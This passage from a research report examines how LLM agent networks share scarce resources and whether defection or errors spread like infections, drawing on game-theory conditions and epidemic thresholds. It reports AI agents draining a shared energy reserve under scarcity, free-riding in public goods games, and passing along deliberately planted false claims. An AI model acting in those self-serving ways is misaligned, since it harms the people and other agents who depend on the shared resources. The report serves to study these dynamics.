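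Groups reduced overloads when capacity was scarce and increased them when it was plentiful. In a test with 15 agents, overloads fell by about 12 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and rose by about 9 points when it was 67%. Johnson attributes the difference to group size. The seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, so at most three moved together, whereas without groups all seven could. When capacity was plentiful, the split made demand more variable than necessary.

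Version 1's agents requested a unit at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. This in effect gave them information about scarcity that the other agents didn't have, which weakens the comparison. The result shows that a well-chosen random rule can beat these models under scarcity, but it doesn't show that simpler models are safer.

Johnson also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. At a capacity of one, agents that followed their predictions won 84% of rounds, although the system was overloaded in 92%. Agents could win an overloaded round only by holding back, so these agents must have won at least three quarters of all rounds without receiving anything.

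### An energy reserve that can run out

In those two experiments, capacity reset fully every round. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied a resource where overuse affects later rounds. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full.

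A round went as follows:

1. Each agent had a surplus of 7.25 kWh during the day, which it could store in its own battery or give to the reserve.
2. The reserve renewed itself, fastest when it was half full and not at all when it was empty.
3. Each agent needed 10 kWh at night. It could reduce some of this demand, use its battery and request the rest from the reserve.
4. If the requests exceeded what was left, every agent received the same fraction of its request and drew the remainder from the public grid.

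Without any savings, the four agents together needed 11 kWh per round from the reserve. The researchers varied only how quickly the reserve refilled. The table shows how far below half full it was, on average, at the end of a round.

| Fastest possible renewal per round | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

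All three models preserved the reserve when it could meet their needs and drained it when it couldn't. At the slowest renewal rate, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. Yet the gap between need and renewal was only 1.83 kWh. If we ignore wear on the reserve, each agent could have closed that gap by cutting its nightly demand by less than 5%.

The agents were told to keep their own electricity supply going, not to protect the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would have drained it under scarcity at 90%. Short-sightedness or a poor understanding of how the reserve renewed itself could therefore produce the failure even without the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

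More reasoning did not reliably help. At the slowest rate of renewal, it cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10% but made no clear difference to the other two models.

### When agents sustain a shared resource

Groups of agents can also restrain themselves. Much of the evidence comes from GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents manage a fishery or a similar resource and can talk between harvests. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The stock can hold 100 units, and whatever remains after a harvest doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can therefore take 10 units each every round forever. If one takes 15 and the others don't adjust, the stock is gone in the fourth round, so a single defector can ruin the whole group without being connected to any other defector.

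*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, mostly because the others reasoned poorly about long-term consequences. But better reasoning does not guarantee cooperation, since *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could write their own laws, fine members for taking too much, move resources between members or expel someone. Self-government raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish for everyone, and the agents voted down laws they had written that would have saved the group.

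Agents sometimes cooperate without such rules. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that shared the capacity of a communication network tended to cooperate when the prompts covered several rounds and presented the game as one in which everyone could gain. This result and the effect of personalities in Mori and Johnson's experiment both suggest that the wording of instructions can matter as much as the structure of the pool.

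### Did overuse spread from one agent to another?

A percolation condition would be relevant only if overuse spread from one agent to another. None of the three experiments on capacity and energy shows such spread. In Mori and Johnson's experiment, agents saw only total demand, so they could respond to the same history but could not copy a particular agent. Johnson's agents also saw only totals. A separate program formed the groups, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form them on their own. In the energy experiment, agents saw the level of the reserve but not one another's withdrawals.

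The energy results also look more like a shared response to scarcity than contagion. If overuse had started with one agent by chance and spread, we would expect the outcome to vary between runs. With Grok at a renewal rate of 10 kWh, the average shortfall was almost identical in all ten runs. Results for the other two models varied more, so the evidence is weaker for them.

Agents could still influence one another through the resource. An agent that sees the reserve falling might take more before it runs out, and so prompt others to do the same. *Optimization of coupling and global collapse in diffusively coupled socio-ecological resource exploitation* (2020) models a related effect among simulated users who also influence one another through social ties. Their resources are linked, like fish stocks in connected lakes. Once the links between resources passed a critical strength, all users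 preferred heavy exploitation, regardless of how fast social influence worked.

GovSim comes closer to allowing imitation because agents see what each of the others harvested. It also shows that the network of relationships can differ from the network of resources. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) arranged the relationships among five agents as a chain, a star or a tree, although all five fished from the same stock. Two defectors at opposite ends of the chain would harm each other directly by depleting the stock they share, but behaviour that spread only through relationships would have to pass through the three agents between them.

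To test whether overuse spreads, researchers could replace one agent with a program that always takes too much, and compare groups that can see its withdrawals with groups that see only the state of the pool. If the other agents took more only when they could see the program's withdrawals, that would be evidence of imitation. With several overlapping pools, they could also check whether overuse reached agents that never shared a pool with the program.

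## Which other survival conditions could be applied to a network of AI agents?

A percolation threshold describes very large systems, but other conditions can be calculated for any network, including a team of five agents. One condition compares the benefit of cooperating with its cost, and a variant covers agents that interact with some agents and copy others. An epidemic threshold can be used to estimate whether something that spreads by contact will persist. None of these conditions tests whether defectors form a connected cluster.

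### How large must the benefit of cooperation be?

In the model that Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, solved, a cooperator pays a cost c and provides a benefit b. The population then changes as follows:

1. Every player plays with all its neighbours and averages its payoff over them.
2. A randomly chosen player gives up its strategy.
3. That player takes over the strategy of one of its neighbours. Neighbours who earned more are slightly more likely to be copied.

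Biologists call this death-birth updating. The player's own payoff doesn't affect what it does next. A lone defector chosen in step 2 always becomes a cooperator, because it has only cooperators to copy. But where players copy only higher earners, a lone defector can be impossible to replace.

The condition for cooperation comes from tracing strategies back to their source. Each player got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from another neighbour, so the history of a strategy is a random walk through the network. Two such walks eventually meet, at the player from whom both strategies descend. If they usually meet soon, the two players are likely to have the same strategy. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for players who are one, two and three random steps apart. Selection favours cooperation if t₃ is greater than t₁ and

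b/c > t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

The two-step distance appears because players two steps apart share a neighbour and compete to be copied by it. A cooperator can win only if its neighbours cooperate more often than its rival's do, by enough to make up for the payoff it gives up by cooperating.

In a chain of four agents, for example, the meeting times are about 2.52, 1.52 and 2.90, so the benefit must be more than 1.52/(2.90 − 2.52) = 4 times the cost.

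If all N players have k neighbours, the critical ratio is

(N − 2) / (N/k − 2)

| Agents (N) | Partners of each agent (k) | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.3 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 10 |
| 12 | 5 | 25 |
| 12 | 6 or more | Cooperation is never favoured |

In large populations, the ratio is close to k, a limit that *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) also derives. In small ones, it is much higher. When k is at least half of N, the denominator is zero or negative, so no benefit is large enough. This rules out cooperation in any team where all the agents exchange work with one another, because everyone an agent helps is also a competitor.

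Many other small networks fail the test too. Allen and colleagues checked every connected network of up to seven players and found that cooperation can be favoured in only one of the six networks of four, seven of the 21 networks of five, and 400 of the 853 networks of seven.

### Stars and regular partners

Cooperation is never favoured in a star either, whatever its size. Every worker's only partner is the lead, so all workers receive the same benefit from it. A cooperating worker also bears the cost of cooperating, so it always earns less than a defecting worker, and the lead is less likely to copy it.

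This is consistent with the earlier example of a star in which a cooperating lead converted its defecting workers. That lead copied only higher earners and so never switched, whereas under death-birth updating the lead has to copy one of its workers whenever its turn comes. The earlier example also began with a cooperator as the lead, while a single cooperator placed at random is far more likely to start as a worker.

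Small changes to the network can reverse the result. If the leads of two large stars are linked, cooperation is favoured once the benefit is more than 2.5 times the cost.

Frequent contact with one partner also helps. Suppose each of 12 agents can work with all the others but has one regular partner, with whom it interacts w times as often as with anyone else. It is also w times as likely to copy that partner, other things being equal. The critical ratio is then

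(w − 2 + N)² / [(w − 2)² − N]

Cooperation becomes possible when w exceeds about 5.5, which means the regular partner accounts for more than about 35% of an agent's interactions. If that partner accounts for half, cooperation requires a benefit 7.7 times the cost. A router that keeps pairing the same agents could therefore support cooperation in a team where random pairing would not.

### What does "favoured" mean?

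In this model, the population always ends up with only cooperators or only defectors. If payoffs made no difference, a single cooperator or defector would take over a population of N with probability 1/N. By this condition, selection favours cooperation if the probability of takeover is above 1/N for a single cooperator and below 1/N for a single defector.

Even when cooperation is favoured, the difference between a single cooperator's chance of taking over and a single defector's can be small. With 100 agents, four partners each and a benefit of five times the cost, suppose the cost of cooperating lowers a player's chance of being copied by about 2.5%. A single cooperator then takes over about 1.2% of the time and a single defector about 0.8%. The condition doesn't predict how long a group of defectors would last before disappearing, which is what the percolation claim is about. *Fixation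 probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) also cautions that the critical ratio alone is not enough to compare how well two networks support cooperation.

The formula is exact only under *weak selection*, when payoffs barely affect who copies whom. In simulations by Allen and colleagues, it was still accurate when cooperating lowered a player's reproductive rate by 2.5%. But it can be badly wrong when payoffs matter more and players follow a different copying rule. For the simplified Prisoner's Dilemma on a large lattice with four neighbours per site, the formula predicts that selection favours cooperation at any temptation T below about 1.67. With Peng and Li's noisy imitation, only defectors were left even at T = 1.05.

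An operator would therefore need to know how strongly performance affects which set-ups people copy. The calculation also requires the payoffs to stay the same, although *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) has extended it to games that change over time.

### What if agents copy someone other than their partners?

The model so far assumes that players copy the neighbours they play with. But AI agents may interact with partners a router assigns, while their operators copy set-ups from someone else. *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco, 2007) studies this case with two networks of the same players. One network determines who plays with whom, and the other who can copy whom.

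Suppose each player plays with h others and can copy g others, and that l players are in both groups. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, cooperation is favoured in a large population if

b/c > hg/l

If the two networks are identical, this becomes b/c > k, as before. The table applies the rule to agents with four partners each.

| Agents whose set-ups an operator might copy (g) | How many of them are also partners (l) | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the cost |
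|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | Cooperation is never favoured |

Overlap matters because copying makes players alike. If a cooperator plays with those who might copy it, or whom it might have copied, it meets other cooperators more often than it would by chance. Without any overlap, its partners are no more likely to cooperate than the rest of the population, so it gives up payoff to cooperate and gets no more help than a defector.

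Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule with an approximation and then tested it in simulations of 100 and 500 players. For example, the rule gives a critical ratio of 12 when h, g and l are 6, 8 and 4. The simulations agreed well with the rule, but cooperators needed a slightly larger benefit than predicted. This difference shrank as the population grew.

The rule fails if operators can copy anyone. With 100 agents, the rule gives a critical ratio of 99 for g = 99 and l = h, which is high but still possible. But the rule requires a population much larger than g. Allen and colleagues' exact formula for separate networks has no such restriction, and it gives −99. The negative value means that cooperation is never favoured, whatever the network of interactions.

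If operators all choose from a public ranking, arranging the agents' contacts into compact groups would not by itself help cooperators under these assumptions. For this to help, operators would have to copy mainly from those whose agents work with their own. This might happen in a group of companies that trade through agents and share their agents' instructions.

Separate copying would also scatter defectors roughly at random over the contact graph, because partners would be no more alike than chance predicts. Whether the defectors percolated would then depend on their number and the ordinary percolation threshold, so a spanning cluster would not show that they needed one another to survive.

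Both conditions also assume players who always cooperate or always defect. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that cooperators can have an advantage in the snowdrift game even with no overlap, so the result depends on the game as well as on who copies whom.

### When does an infection persist?

Another approach treats defection as an infection. An infected agent infects each healthy neighbour at rate β and recovers at rate δ. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the standard condition that the infection dies out if β/δ is below 1/λ and can persist if it is above. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of linked agents and a 0 for every other pair.

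The eigenvalue measures how quickly the number of paths through the network grows with their length. If every agent has k neighbours, the eigenvalue is k. In a star, it is the square root of the number of workers. An infected lead infects about 25β/δ of its 25 workers before it recovers, and each infected worker infects the lead again about β/δ times. The infection sustains itself if 25(β/δ)² is greater than one, which means β/δ must be above 0.2.

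| Network of 26 agents | Average number of partners | Epidemic threshold for β/δ | Benefit needed for cooperation, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four partners each | 4 | 0.25 | 5.3 |
| Star with 25 workers | 1.9 | 0.2 | Never favoured |
| Everyone connected | 25 | 0.04 | Never favoured |

The star has fewer than half as many links as the network with four partners each, but its threshold is lower because of the hub. An infection persists most easily when every agent is linked to every other. In a network this small, the infection will eventually die out by chance even above the threshold, so the condition predicts only whether it tends to grow at first.

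### Thresholds for errors among AI agents

Several studies from 2026 apply epidemic models to language-model agents, mostly to study how false claims spread. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) asked whether a network can have enough links for agents to check one another's answers but too few for an error to take hold.

In their model, an agent that accepts a false claim passes it on until someone corrects it. The average number of further agents infected by each infected agent, early in the spread, is

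R = qτλ

where q is the probability that an agent accepts a claim it receives and τ is the average number of times an infected agent exposes each neighbour before being corrected. An error tends to multiply if R is greater than one.

Niu and colleagues combined this with a simple model of majority voting. If each agent's own answer is right 65% of the time and all answers are independent, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. In a network of 32 agents with τ = 0.12, where agents accept a third of the claims they receive (q = 1/3), errors die out if each agent has fewer than 25 neighbours, so any number from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. If agents accept two thirds of claims, errors multiply once each agent has 13 neighbours, so no number of neighbours meets both.

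If each agent has a fixed number of messages to divide among its neighbours, adding neighbours means fewer messages to each. R is then the same for every network in which all agents have at least one neighbour to message. Extra links therefore make errors more likely to spread only if they also increase the total number of messages.

The researchers also ran 500 simulations for each setting and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven of the 32 agents accepted the claim.

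| Chance of accepting a claim | Neighbours per agent | R | Runs with an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
| 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% |
| 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% |
| 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% |

Outbreaks became more common as R rose, with no sudden change at R = 1. As with percolation, a small network has no sharp threshold.

An experiment with six copies of Grok-4.3 gave results in the same direction. The researchers gave one agent a false answer and counted how many of its direct neighbours accepted it, over 36 invented tasks. On average, 0.67 neighbours accepted it when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four and 1.67 when each had five. In all three cases, this was a third of the neighbours.

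The experiment's design largely determined that one-third share. The prompt gave the neighbour's answer a reliability of 80%, while the six agents' own information had reliabilities from 74% to 90%. Only two of the six had information less reliable than 80%. In all 420 decisions, the agents followed the more reliable source, or said they were unsure when the two were equally reliable. The experiment therefore shows that more links expose more agents to errors, but it doesn't measure how readily agents accept them in ordinary work.

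*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimated the transmission and recovery rates from the messages of agent teams. The researchers planted an outdated notice in one agent's instructions and recorded which agents relied on it. The fitted chance of passing the error along a link in one round ranged from 37% to 92%, while that of recovery was at most 2.5%. Even at the lowest transmission rate, β/δ was about 15. The epidemic threshold is 1 or less in any network with at least one two-way link, so β/δ would be far above it in almost every design, and the threshold would not help a developer choose between designs.

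The eigenvalue can also be misleading when messages travel only one way. In a chain where each agent writes only to the next, the eigenvalue is zero, so by this condition errors can't sustain themselves. A single error can still reach the last agent and spoil the final product.

Other work treats the threshold as something to measure for each system. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas that agents pass on to one another. It gives a rough rule that an idea tends to spread if each agent interacts with more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing it on in one interaction. If p is 5%, each agent would need to interact with more than 20 others. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses an eigenvalue condition that accounts for some agents having a stronger influence than others. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), repeated contacts,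 limited capacity and shared causes of failure can all shift the threshold. The paper also counts shared resources as possible routes of transmission, so a network that includes only messages may miss some links.

### Why defection may not spread like an infection

In the basic epidemic model, how infectious an infected agent is does not depend on the state of its other neighbours. But a defector earns less as more of its neighbours defect, so it becomes less attractive to copy.

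Recovery also works differently. In the epidemic model, an infected agent recovers at the same rate even if everyone around it is infected. An imitating defector can become a cooperator only by copying one, so a group of defectors with no cooperating neighbours never recovers. Whether a defector with cooperating neighbours switches depends on how much it and its neighbours earn. Cooperation and defection both spread through the network, and each can replace the other.

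The epidemic threshold also assumes *simple contagion*, in which each exposure acts separately and contact with a single infected neighbour can be enough to spread the infection. In *complex contagion*, people or agents adopt something only after seeing several others do so. Copying based on performance can work this way. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) simulated firms that decide whether to adopt digital technology by looking at better-performing firms. A firm that observed 20 others typically adopted only after about nine successful ones had, and a firm that observed 50 only after about 25 had. By then, nearly all the better performers it could see had adopted.

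There is also some evidence of complex contagion among AI agents. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent's chance of adopting a belief followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first and then rising steeply. Beliefs spread further on networks where an agent's neighbours were also connected to one another. Removing an established belief was harder than preventing it from taking hold, so a single threshold cannot describe both starting and stopping the spread in such a population. As with the committed minorities in the naming game, a few initial adopters may fail to spread a belief where a larger group succeeds.

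Those experiments concern beliefs, and an agent may defect without believing anything false. Still, the epidemic picture sometimes fits defectors. In Szabó and Tőke's lattice model, wandering groups split and disappeared much as local outbreaks do. But researchers would have to measure how often groups split or disappear, because they can't infer this from a single contact between a defector and a cooperator.

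### How could researchers test defector percolation directly?

A direct test would compare connected defectors with isolated ones while keeping everything else about the network the same. The design proposed below is based on the lattice experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, which had 625 agents with four neighbours each.

The main difficulty is that isolated defectors normally earn more than connected ones, because they have more cooperators to exploit. If isolated defectors survived longer, their higher earnings could be the reason.

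Rings avoid this problem. Suppose each agent in a random network has four links, and 60 agents begin as defectors. The defectors form a single ring in one version and 15 separate rings of four in the other. In both versions, every defector has two defecting and two cooperating neighbours. With the payoffs from the earlier experiment, each defector earns 20 units in the first round, and each cooperator linked to only one defector earns 21.

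The researchers could turn the large ring into small ones by swapping links, a method that Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, used to change a network without changing anyone's number of neighbours. A swap works as follows:

1. Choose two links, A–B and C–D, and remove them.
2. Connect A to D and B to C instead.

If all four agents in a swap belong to the ring and the links are chosen correctly, the swap cuts off a ring of four. Fourteen such swaps produce all 15 rings. Every cooperator keeps the same number of neighbours.

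Another version would have 60 defectors with no links between them. This would most directly test whether isolated defectors can last, but each would earn 40 units at first, more than defectors in the rings earn. Comparing the two versions therefore couldn't separate the effect of isolation from that of higher payoffs.

Each agent would receive one of two sets of instructions, which the researchers had tested beforehand to make sure that one usually led to cooperation and the other to defection. They would then run every network under different copying rules:

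| Copying rule | What it would test |
|---|---|
| None; instructions stay the same | Whether conduct spreads because agents respond to their neighbours |
| Copy a neighbour who earned more | Whether connected defectors last longer under imitation, as in the 2014 model |
| Copy anyone who earned more | Whether the effect disappears when copying no longer follows the contact graph |
| Copy a random neighbour, whatever it earned | Whether payoffs matter, or only the copying itself |

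The researchers would need to record both the instructions and the choices. Without copying, the defecting instructions can't disappear, but the agents that have them might still start to cooperate.

Researchers should follow all 60 defectors and their imitators in each version. Comparing one small ring with the large one would be misleading, because a group of 60 would usually outlast a group of four simply by having more members to lose. They should also track whether the small rings grow and join up. If the rings survive only by doing so, that would fit the claim that separate groups either percolate or die out. If they stay small and separate for as long as the large ring lasts, the claim is wrong for these agents and this copying rule.

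Because a single network size cannot show percolation, the researchers could repeat the test with 1,250 and 2,500 agents, keeping the share of defectors the same. The single ring would grow to 120 and then 240 members, while the small rings would still have four each. If connection matters as the percolation claim implies, the difference in survival between the single ring and the small rings should remain or increase.

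The starting share of cooperators may also affect the result. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found that when half the players started as cooperators, regular lattices and rings ended with more cooperation than completely random networks. When only a tenth started as cooperators, cooperators were more likely to die out on the regular networks. A test that starts with about 10% defectors would therefore not show what happens when half the agents start as defectors, as in the 2014 study.

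The experiment would be large but feasible. A run of 100 rounds with 625 agents takes 62,500 decisions, so 20 runs for each combination of the three networks and four copying rules would take 15 million. Researchers could first simulate simple imitators, which need almost no computing power, and use language models only for the settings where connection made a difference. They should then test several models, because levels of cooperation differ widely between them.
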